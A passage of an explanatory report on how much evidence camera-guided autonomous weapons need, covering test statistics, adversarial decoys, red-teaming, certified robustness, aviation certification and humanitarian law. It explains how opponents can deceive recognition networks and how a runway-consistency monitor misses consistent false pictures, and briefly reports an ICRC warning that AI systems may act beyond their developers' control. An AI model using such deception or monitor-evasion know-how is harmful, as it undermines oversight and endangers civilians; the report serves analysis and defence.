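The flights also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. If a weapon makes 100 flights at each of 300 sites, and the background or the light makes it either always work or always fail at a given site, the 30,000 flights provide only 300 independent results. The limit is then 1 percent, not 0.01 percent. Similarly, repeated flights over one test range measure how consistently the weapon performs there, but they are weak evidence of how it will perform over another town.

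After retraining the network, engineers can rely on the old trials only if they have reason to think that the new network behaves similarly. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of changes made after the first operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features still work, and recommends simulation whenever feasible. A computer can easily run 30,000 simulated flights, but the limit then applies to the simulator's scenes, and someone still has to show that real scenes resemble them.

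### What Ukraine's acceptance tests measured

Ukraine's tests of September 2026 show how an army at war gathers evidence. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes them as the country's first large-scale comparison of automatic guidance under one scenario with clear criteria. Each drone flew two kilometres and then had to find and hit a moving vehicle. The stated purpose was to buy the most effective products as quickly as possible, and the ministry recommended buying from all six companies that passed.

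A company that passed with two hits in three attempts has shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that its drone hits at least 14 percent of the time under those conditions. Three hits out of three would raise that figure to 37 percent.

The tests provide even less evidence about unintended engagements. The published scenario has one target vehicle and mentions no civilian vehicles or people that a drone might attack by mistake. Seven companies had at most three attempts each, or 21 in total. Even 21 attempts without a wrong hit, pooled as if the seven products were one, would be consistent with a wrong-hit rate of up to 13 percent.

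The tests were still reasonable. Ukraine needed to know which products could do the task at all, and a failed attempt with a small drone costs little. The ministry also says that a human decides whether to use the technology, so the pilot should already have ruled out the most obvious mistakes. The results would be inadequate for a drone that searches a town for its own targets, because nobody would have ruled out those mistakes beforehand.

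### Why random trials do not limit an opponent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future scenes come from the same source as the test scenes, but an opponent can choose the worst scene available. Suppose one arrangement in a million makes a detector report a tank where there is none. Testing 30,000 random scenes has a 97 percent chance of missing it. The test correctly shows that such arrangements are rare, but an opponent who finds one can reuse it, raising the failure rate in those places from one in a million to almost 100 percent.

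The overall failure rate depends on how often the weapon meets an opponent who has prepared the scene. If it fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary flights and 9 in 10 flights over a prepared scene, and 1 in 5 flights is over a prepared scene, it fails on about 18 percent of all flights. Nearly all of those failures happen over prepared scenes. The random trials provided no information about these scenes, and running another million would not provide any.

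Red-teaming, in which testers play the opponent, is the natural way to meet the directive's requirement for tests against adaptive opponents. It is much better than random trials, but the number of teams matters more than the number of flights, because each team tends to repeat its own ideas. If ten independent teams all fail to deceive a weapon, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the chance that another team of the same quality would succeed is still 26 percent, and a better team might succeed easily.

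Certificates can cover part of this gap because they hold whichever permitted change the opponent chooses. Combining them with random sampling also accounts for the variety of scenes. If engineers select 300 scenes at random from the intended operating conditions, and the software is right on every one and has a certificate for it, then they can be 95 percent confident that it is wrong or lacks a certificate on at most 1 percent of scenes drawn the same way. On the rest, no change within the perturbation set can make it err.

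This would be strong evidence, but current methods fall far short of it. PatchCleanser could not certify 38 percent of its ImageNet pictures against a fairly small patch, so certifying 300 pictures in a row would be practically impossible. The opponent may also choose the scene, for instance by moving vehicles to a background that rarely appeared in the sample.

### What DARPA's GARD programme delivered

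The Pentagon's most direct attempt to close this gap was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme DARPA announced in 2019. The agency wanted defences against whole classes of attack, realistic ways to test those defences, and a theory of why learning systems are vulnerable.

The most visible products were for testing. In December 2021 DARPA publicised Armory, a platform that runs attacks and defences under repeatable conditions, along with a software library of known attacks and defences, the APRICOT photographs and training material on how to evaluate a defence. Researchers who test their own defence can easily choose a weak attack, but a shared platform lets others repeat the test with stronger ones.

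GARD improved the evidence that armies can collect, but these products measure only empirical robustness, so they fall well short of the guarantee in the program's title. The certificates that researchers have published since GARD began are still narrow.

Later DARPA programmes treat testing and guarantees separately. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled military systems in operational conditions. AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) explores whether mathematical methods can guarantee what an AI system can do beyond the particular tests it has passed. Separating the two seems sensible because a red team can examine a weapon now, while AIQ is still investigating whether useful guarantees are possible.

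### The case for fielding on tests and updates

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is the most prominent advocate of speed. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in September when announcing a new military command for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than one's own side does. The memo's deadlines concern a commander, careers and legal powers, not standards of evidence.

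Large destructive trials are more affordable when the weapons are cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a guidance module from The Fourth Law starts at $150 and adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone, which puts the complete drone at roughly $900 to $1,650. If every trial destroyed one drone, 30,000 trials would cost about $27 million to $50 million. An army that buys drones by the million could afford this once, but not after every software update.

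Updates are central to the argument because countermeasures change. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date six months after its adoption and must account for what adversaries are introducing. Weapons can go out of date in the same way. If Russian troops adopt a new paint scheme in March, a network retrained in April may be safer than one approved slowly on excellent evidence from the previous year. Directive 3000.09 partly reflects this reasoning, since it requires testers to show before fielding that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

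Delay also leads to deaths, and Hegseth applied this argument to defences against drones in a memo of 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system. Under the memo, each part of the armed forces must use test results that another has already accepted, and officials should grant interim approval when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

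The memo does not cover attack drones, which are only partly comparable to base defences. A base under attack without a working defence may lose people that night, so the harm from delay is clear. For an attack drone, the harm from delay depends on what other weapons are available. Soldiers bear most of the risk of waiting for a better weapon, while civilians near the target, who have no say in the decision, bear much of the risk of using one too early.

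Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried about haste than many critics. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit their targets, but a weaker interest in evidence about rare errors that harm bystanders, particularly where nobody investigates the strike afterwards.

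### The case for stronger evidence

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, argued the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order to revise the directive. He warned that compressed testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also pointed out that an opponent may want such an incident, because a country that hosts American forces might respond by restricting their bases or flights. Such an opponent would look for a scene that makes the weapon kill the wrong people, and random trials do not protect against that.

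Gallego asked Hegseth how the department would balance rapid adoption against this kind of manipulation. A week later, he told NOTUS that he had received no reply. He did not ask for mathematical proof, and the Senate draft would not require it. In American politics, the dispute is mainly about whether to keep, strengthen or shorten testing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that frontier AI systems (the most advanced general models) are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". His objection is limited evidence about camera guidance, because a small network that recognises vehicles is a very different system. Such a network could be more reliable at its one task or much easier to deceive.

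A more specific argument for proof is that identical copies fail together. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original 2012 directive, warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that large numbers of weapons of the same type could fail at once. Suppose that 1,000 drones each have a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong thing. If their errors are independent, about ten will do so, and almost never more than 25. If they all share a flaw triggered by one kind of scene, there may be no wrong hits for a long time and then hundreds in a day. The average can be the same in both cases, so a failure rate from ordinary testing does not distinguish them.

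An army that uses several different networks, as Ukraine already does to some extent, probably limits the damage from a single flaw. But variety cannot guarantee that an opponent's pattern will work on only one product, because different networks can share weaknesses, especially if engineers trained them on similar pictures. In RAND's experiment, attacks developed on a substitute network also worked well against the original.

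Opponents can also capture weapons and study them, as Ukrainian specialists did with Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia. Someone with a working copy of a network can try thousands of arrangements without risk and use only those that defeat it, so tests lose much of their value. A proof would still hold, because it covers every permitted change even if the opponent knows the network completely.

Encryption and anti-tamper devices, which Directive 3000.09 requires where appropriate, can slow an opponent's study of a captured weapon. Frequent updates also help by making the captured copy outdated, if they reach the front faster than the opponent learns. Updates work less well for missiles that spend years in storage, and they may leave an old weakness in place if engineers do not know it exists.

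Supporters of testing argue more convincingly that the available proofs are too narrow to cover painted vehicles, tyres on aircraft or dummies, and that armed forces could wait indefinitely for one that does. Requiring a proof might even do harm if engineers choose a less accurate network only because it is easier to certify, since that network could make more ordinary mistakes near civilians.

Slowness is a weaker objection, because the work can be divided among computers. At 100 seconds per picture, checking 10,000 small test pictures takes nearly 12 days on one computer but less than three hours on 100. An army could therefore repeat a fixed set of proofs after each update and withhold any network that loses certificates. This would fit the directive, which already requires checks that changes have not weakened critical safety features, using the best means and methods available to the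 department. With current verifiers, the proofs would be useful for small networks and faint changes to a picture, but the red team would still have to test decoys and altered scenes.

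## What civil aviation requires of a camera-guided system

Civil aviation regulators require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes this as an "inverse relationship" between how likely a failure is and how severe its effect would be. For large aeroplanes, long-standing guidance on the safety rules expresses this principle in numbers. Engineers also assign each function a design assurance level, which determines how strictly they must develop and check it.

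| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Discomfort or minor injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
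| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion is partly a convention. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the total:

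1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

By the 3/*n* rule, supporting this figure with 95 percent confidence would take three billion flight hours without the failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that many hours, and any important change to the design would cast doubt on whether the hours already flown still counted as evidence.

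Engineers partly get around this by combining systems. If two independent instruments each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and 300,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to support the figure for each instrument. The calculation does not apply to two cameras that feed the same neural network, because their failures are not independent and the same fog or unfamiliar runway could cause errors in both.

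Regulators do not usually calculate a failure rate for software. EASA explains that only hardware is assumed to fail at random, while software errors come from development. Developers therefore write down what the software must do, trace every requirement to the code and test it. For a level A program, they produce very strong evidence about how they built it, but nobody has measured its failure rate at one in a billion.

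This approach does not work for neural networks, because nobody can trace thousands of learned values to written requirements. Code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, also loses its meaning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can exercise an entire neural network, so coverage would be 100 percent after one picture.

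### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which extends development checks to the data and the training. EASA details it in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper's worked examples include a visual landing aid and Boeing's taxiing system.

Developers first state the operating conditions, such as the range of distances, weather and runway types. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls this statement a key part of the developer's argument, but notes that regulators give no guidance on which tools and methods to use. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, report that EASA expects developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the stated conditions, and that no standard engineering method exists for this. Ten conditions with ten ranges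 each produce ten billion combinations, far more than anyone could photograph.

Developers must also show that their data are accurate and represent these conditions, and keep records that link each version of the network to its data and training. If they convert the network for the aircraft's computer, they must show that the conversion has not made it worse. This addresses the risk that what was verified for the original network does not hold for a compressed copy.

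EASA also requires the network to generalise and to be robust. Generalising means working on new inputs as well as on those in the training data, and EASA wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs. Robustness means continuing to work despite noise, small changes to the input and unusual situations. Developers should also measure the probability of each way the network could fail. The problem with testing applies here too, because tests cannot measure probabilities anywhere near as low as one in a billion.

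Formal methods, including the network verifiers described earlier, could help demonstrate robustness. In EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency and Collins Aerospace used them in 2023 on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They found that formal methods can support several of EASA's objectives, but the tools need more development to handle larger networks. The bearing estimator serves maintenance crews on the ground, so its success is weak evidence that formal methods would work for a camera that guides a landing. EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence and does not require them.

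According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept no machine learning in items at levels A and B, the most safety-critical, and at other levels will accept only networks that finish learning before they enter service. A system that landed a passenger aircraft by camera alone would normally be excluded, because a wrong position close to the ground could destroy the aircraft.

### Where the rules stand

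EASA's concept papers are not binding, but the agency can use them to set conditions for individual projects. On 10 November 2025 it formally proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. EASA expects these to maintain the current level of safety and links them to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal should add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

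The concept papers also sort systems by how much control a person keeps. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act while a person supervises and can intervene. At Level 3 supervision is limited or absent. EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 for the first time in a proposed third issue, published on 3 June and open for comments until 12 August. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals of systems with machine learning by the end of 2025. EASA (2026) did not mention any in its account of its work for a September conference of aviation authorities.

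The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. One early project is a Collins Aerospace network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company and the FAA chose it because it is only advisory, at level D. They agreed on what evidence would show that it complies with the rules.

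The FAA considered it possible that regulators would have common methods for highly critical systems within three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It lists formal methods as a research topic and says the largest challenge is showing "innocuity", roughly that a system does nothing harmful beyond its intended function. For a weapon, the closest equivalent is that it attacks nothing other than its intended target.

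Both regulators are counting on a joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee writing it began work in 2019. EUROCAE (2025), the European standards body, opened a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then planned to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. More work would remain even after publication. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, concludes that safety-critical uses still require significant advances in both assurance and certification.

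### A camera-based landing system

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to put some of these requirements into practice. Their system, like the one in the Airbus pose-estimation study, calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the four runway corners that a neural network marks. They added an uncertainty estimate from the network for each corner and a separate check that can reject the result.

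The network gives the uncertainty as a standard deviation σ, in pixels. About 68 percent of errors should be smaller than σ and about 95 percent smaller than 2σ. To teach the network to report a realistic σ, training uses a penalty that depends on both σ and the actual error *e*. In its standard form, the penalty for each coordinate is

*e*²/(2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 if the network outputs a σ of 1, about 1.2 if it outputs 2, and about 1.5 if it outputs 4. The penalty is therefore lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's errors, and higher when σ understates or overstates it.

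Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 pictures and validated them on 1,261. The average error on the validation pictures was 0.5 pixels for the best of the three networks and 0.8 for the smaller one used to test the monitor. The networks processed 30 to 60 pictures per second on an ordinary laptop. The reported uncertainties were close to the real errors but slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use.

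These are good results, but a small error in pixels can be a large one in metres. If a runway 45 metres wide appears 45 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away, measuring it as 44 pixels makes the aircraft seem about 70 metres farther away than it is. The validation pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, so they are weaker evidence of performance on new runways. Even if none of the 1,261 pictures had produced a dangerous error, the 3/*n* rule would support an upper limit of only about 0.24 percent on the rate of dangerous errors per picture.

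### How the monitor rejects a doubtful estimate

A network can be confident and badly wrong when it sees something unfamiliar, so its own σ is not a sufficient safeguard. The monitor instead checks whether the four corners fit the known shape of the runway. It adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal:

1. The program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marked corners.
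2. It calculates where the real corners would appear from there.
3. It divides the remaining differences by the reported uncertainties and adds up the squares, with a correction for the fitting.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, it rejects the whole estimate.

The four corners supply eight numbers, and the position and orientation use up six of them, which leaves two for checking. If the uncertainties are right, the probability that a sound estimate exceeds a threshold *t* is

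exp(−*t*/2)

A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1 percent of sound estimates, and one of 13.8 rejects 0.1 percent. At 30 pictures per second, even 0.1 percent means a false alarm about every 33 seconds, so an aircraft should not abandon a landing because of a single alarm. These rates hold only if the network's uncertainties are accurate. If the real errors are 20 percent larger than the network predicts, the threshold of 9.2 rejects about 4 percent of sound estimates instead of 1 percent. If the network overstates its uncertainties, the monitor rejects fewer sound estimates but misses more faults.

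Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor by moving the far end of the runway in the network's results by 184 metres, imitating a mistake the network had made. No aircraft position fits such a distorted runway, and the totals were clearly separate from those for normal pictures. This shows that the monitor can detect a large error of one kind. The study gives no detection or false-alarm rate and did not test deliberate attacks. The final comparison in the printed procedure is reversed and would reject the estimates that fit best. This is probably a misprint, because the explanation and the results follow the correct rule.

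A more important weakness is that the monitor cannot detect errors that shift all four corners just as a different aircraft position would, because the corners then fit that false position perfectly. For small errors, six of the eight independent ways the corners can move look like a movement of the aircraft, and only the other two reveal a fault. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets worse as the errors become more closely related.

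Their study does not cover what happens after the alert. In a complete system, the aircraft could then ignore the camera and continue on other instruments, or hand control to the pilot. If neither is good enough, it goes around, climbing away to try again or fly to another airport. EASA gives the example of a Level 2 system that decides at a set height whether to land, while the pilot can still overrule it and go around. The monitor only has to detect uncertainty early enough for one of these options to work.

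The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the main system. During a landing, the backup is to climb away, which is safe in most situations but does not get the passengers to the runway.

### How a weapon differs

The landing monitor depends on accurate knowledge of a fixed runway. A weapon's target may move, and the people around it may want to mislead the camera by creating the kind of consistent false picture that the monitor cannot detect. In civil aviation, such a picture would normally be a rare accident. Developers also cannot promise complete coverage of the operating conditions if an opponent can invent new ones.

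A weapon usually cannot make a second approach either, because it may be unable to turn away in time or to come down safely afterward. It is also less supervised than most systems EASA has considered. The agency classifies a system by its highest capability, so a drone that can finish an attack after losing its link would be at Level 3, even if its pilot can usually intervene.

Airlines have a direct interest in preventing rare errors because these can kill the pilots and passengers aboard. An attack drone carries nobody, and the army using it may never learn whom the drone's errors killed. EASA expects developers to record data and keep reassessing safety in service, which works only if someone finds out about the failures.

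Finally, EASA and the FAA do not build or sell the aircraft they approve, whereas the Pentagon orders, uses and approves its own weapons. Even its operational test office answers to the same defense secretary. Independent certification does not guarantee safety, and two crashes of certified Boeing 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But investigators published the causes, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet until Boeing had changed the design. No outside authority could ground the type of drone that hit Zaporizhzhia until its design was changed.

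### Should the civil standard apply to weapons?

Civil aviation classes a failure that kills several people as catastrophic. The case for applying its standard to weapons is that deaths on the ground are no less serious when a weapon causes them. Directive 3000.09 already applies the same principle by tying the standard of evidence to the consequences of an unintended engagement. If an army put wrong hits on people in the catastrophic class, the software that selects targets would need level A, where EASA currently accepts no machine learning. Weapons also face adversaries, so a manufacturer who claims to have enough evidence for such a weapon is claiming to have solved a harder version of a problem that civil aviation has not solved.

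Critics can reply that a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours makes no sense in war. Suppose an army flies two million drones a year for half an hour each. At that rate, the fleet would hit the wrong people about once in a thousand years. Artillery and piloted drones do so far more often, so the rule would ban the new weapon and leave less accurate ones in use. Soldiers can also die while the army waits for approval, and the joint aviation standard has already been in preparation for seven years.

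For small drones, the FAA accepts a lower standard than for airliners, and suggests that level D may be enough even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. The lower standard is reasonable for a light drone with a camera, which will rarely kill anyone when it falls, but the same argument would be weak if the drone carried a warhead over a city.

A more useful civil rule for war is EASA's principle that AI should add no risk compared with an equivalent traditional system. An army can use it to compare a guided drone with the weapon it replaces, but the result depends on whether the army counts wrong hits per flight or per target destroyed. Suppose that 100 piloted drones destroy 20 targets and hit the wrong thing twice, while 100 guided drones destroy 70 targets and hit the wrong thing four times. The guided drones make twice as many wrong hits per flight, but only about one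 for every 18 targets destroyed, compared with one for every ten for the piloted drones. At these rates, the guided drones are safer for bystanders only if the army flies fewer than half as many of them.

The critics are right about the billion hours, but their argument does not apply to the rest of the civil system. An army at war can still write down the conditions in which a weapon works, keep a record of each software version, and let someone outside the programme examine the evidence. EASA suggests that regulators ask every applicant what the system should not be used for, a question a drone manufacturer could answer before the next delivery.

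## Humanitarian law, the treaty talks and the demand for predictability

Weapons have no independent certifier, but everyone who uses them must obey international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war. Most of the rules relevant to guidance errors are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and Britain are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not, although many of its rules on attacks also bind them as customary law. None of these rules mentions certificates or sets a maximum error rate, so a reviewer has to work out what evidence about deception each duty requires.

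### Distinction and proportionality

Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and may attack only fighters and military objectives. They must also avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, so deciding on an attack involves more than identifying a target, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

A commander who attacks a building in the reasonable but mistaken belief that it holds soldiers has usually broken no rule. But the Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether soldiers can still aim a camera-guided weapon when an opponent alters the scene. Where opponents commonly use a cheap pattern that sends most drones to the wrong object, the weapon arguably fails this test, even if it works well over undisturbed ground.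 A certificate would help only for patterns within the perturbation set.

When there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. No rule defines this doubt in terms of a confidence score. The classifier that reported "truck" with a score of 0.66 would leave obvious doubt, but a good decoy might receive a score of 0.99 and a robustness certificate.

An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. When software picks the target, the average harm depends on everything it might pick:

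expected harm = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the weapon strikes object *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the number of civilians who would die there. Suppose the weapon has a 90 percent chance of striking an isolated army truck, a 9 percent chance of striking a vehicle beside five civilians, and a 1 percent chance of striking a tanker beside 40. The expected harm is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 deaths. If a pattern shifts 70 percentage points of probability from the army truck to the vehicle beside five civilians, the expected harm rises to 4.35 deaths.

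A commander can hardly judge proportionality without some idea of these probabilities, even though the judgement is not a calculation. If there were a proof that no permitted pattern could change the weapon's choice, the figure would stay at 0.85, but it would still have to come from tests and from knowledge of who is in the area.

### Precautions and calling off an attack

People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the duty grows as better tools become available. Nobody can demand a proof that a weapon's guidance will resist good decoys, because no such proof exists. But an army that launched a weapon after ignoring a failed attempt to prove its guidance robust would struggle to argue that it had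 done everything feasible.

Other precautions may protect civilians better. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of possible treaty elements dated 18 December 2025, recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. The GGE on LAWS, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, met in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

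Some of these limits hold even if the camera is completely deceived. A limit on flight time is one, because no pattern on the ground can lengthen the flight. A drone that searches at 30 metres per second for ten minutes can reach anything within 18 kilometres, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. If it can fly for only one minute, it can reach about 10 square kilometres, which people could check beforehand for schools and bus stops. A boundary drawn on a map is a weaker safeguard because the drone must know its own position to stay inside it, and an opponent may be able to falsify that position.

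Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. With last-mile autonomy and a jammed link, the pilot cannot learn this after the lock. The duty still falls on people, because humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", in the words of the 2025 draft. The pilot therefore has to judge in advance whether the scene could change before impact, which is often possible for a three-second dive but much harder for a ten-minute search.

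Software could break off the attack instead, but robustness can then conflict with the law. A red cross is a small visual pattern that gives a vehicle legal protection, and a white flag may announce a surrender. If a certificate guarantees that no small patch can change the answer "truck", a red cross can't change it either. A stronger guarantee makes the software more certain to miss a sign of protection, unless engineers add a separate check for such signs. An opponent could then stop the drone by displaying a sign falsely, although this would be unlawful.

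### Reviewing new weapons under Article 36

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself and need not publish the result. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol, the state must consider the weapon's normal or expected use but need not foresee every misuse.

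Whether deception is part of the expected use depends on the opponent. It clearly is if opposing troops already paint vehicles to confuse recognition software, and a review based only on undisturbed scenes would then examine the wrong circumstances. A certificate could settle a narrow point for the reviewer, who would still need red-team tests for decoys and rearranged scenes. Because the article refers to "some or all circumstances", the review can also restrict how soldiers use the weapon, for example by prohibiting its use near towns.

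States disagree about who must conduct such a review. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that Article 36 makes these reviews a legal obligation. At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, Ukraine's delegate called weapons reviews an emerging standard of international law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate, records him saying that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey accepted the wording on reviews only on the understanding that each state follows its own existing obligations.

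States have found it particularly hard to agree on how to review updated weapons. The 2025 draft recommended a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. In September the delegates debated whether "material" was a better word than "substantial". A week after the session ended, the United States named the review of modified systems among the topics the group had not had enough time to agree on, and France listed it among the elements missing from the result. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

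This gap is serious for neural networks because every retraining changes them. If an army retrains a network every month and its lawyers review the weapon only once, after a year their review applies to a network 12 versions old. Requiring a new review for every version would be thorough but might leave soldiers with outdated software. A workable compromise might be to approve a range of changes in advance, together with tests and proofs that every new version must pass.

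### When the defender deceives the weapon

Article 37 of the Protocol permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, so painted vehicles, dummy tanks and tyres placed on bombers are lawful in principle. A printed pattern that affects only software seems to be a permitted ruse too.

Perfidy, by contrast, is unlawful. It means killing, injuring or capturing opponents by leading them to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. The Protocol separately forbids misuse of the red cross emblem. A soldier who paints one on an armed truck to keep drones away breaks that rule immediately, and may also commit perfidy if the crew uses the disguise to kill. The law is less clear about a pattern that makes software detect an ambulance where people see only coloured shapes, since the pattern deceives no person directly.

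In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik argues that countermeasures against military AI make it unclear which side should bear an attacker's duties. He proposes a test based on foreseeable harm to determine when responsibility passes from the weapon's user to the countermeasure's author.

Suppose soldiers hide a tank under a net, and a drone that can no longer find it crashes into a house. Under a test of this kind, the attacker would probably remain responsible, because hiding a tank does not normally steer a weapon towards anyone. But if the soldiers put up a pattern at a bus stop knowing that it makes the drone's detector register a tank there, they have in effect chosen where the weapon will strike. They would then owe the people there the same care as if they had launched the drone themselves.

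A foreseeability test could reward soldiers for not trying out a pattern on a captured drone before putting it up, because they could then claim that they did not foresee where it would send the weapon. The Protocol partly closes this loophole by requiring armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations and requiring defenders, where feasible, to take precautions to protect civilians under their control. Using an untested countermeasure in a crowded street would be hard to reconcile with either duty.

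Responsibility does not have to pass completely from the attacker to the defender. An attacker who has watched several drones veer towards bus stops can foresee the next diversion as well as the defender can. In an investigation, a valid certificate of robustness to the pattern would be evidence that the attacker had taken care, while a failed verification that the attacker knew about would be evidence that they had not.

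### The Red Cross's case against unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, has long asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its central argument is that someone who activates such a weapon must judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful, yet may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest, as Anews reported in November. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," ICRC official Cordula Droege said, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

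In a working paper for the September session, ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a bridge or a petrol station can become a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use. This restriction is easier to apply with a camera than the general rule, because a tank's appearance is good evidence of its status, while an army truck may look like a bakery truck. It would also rule out autonomous attacks on propane tanks at an ordinary petrol station, the likely target of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. It would not solve the problem of decoys, or of a real tank beside a house.

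In November the ICRC also warned more broadly that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). This warning applies less well to camera guidance, because a small recognition network does not pursue plans of its own. Such a network is unpredictable because nobody can foresee every scene it will encounter or, in most cases, predict its output without running it.

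Liang reports that the Pentagon pressured Anthropic earlier in 2026. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute concerned general AI models, not camera seekers.

### Predictable, reliable and provably robust

In September, states argued at length about whether autonomous weapons should be "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable". Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although they are common technical terms. Australia wanted to require only that a system be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. Ukraine defended "predictable" and "reliable" as common sense, since any responsible commander wants both.

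In ordinary usage, a weapon is predictable if people can foresee its effects, and reliable if it usually does what it should. Provable robustness concerns only whether the output of the weapon's software is stable. Three imaginary weapons show that a weapon can have some of these properties without the others.

| Weapon | Predictable effects? | Reliable? | Provably robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
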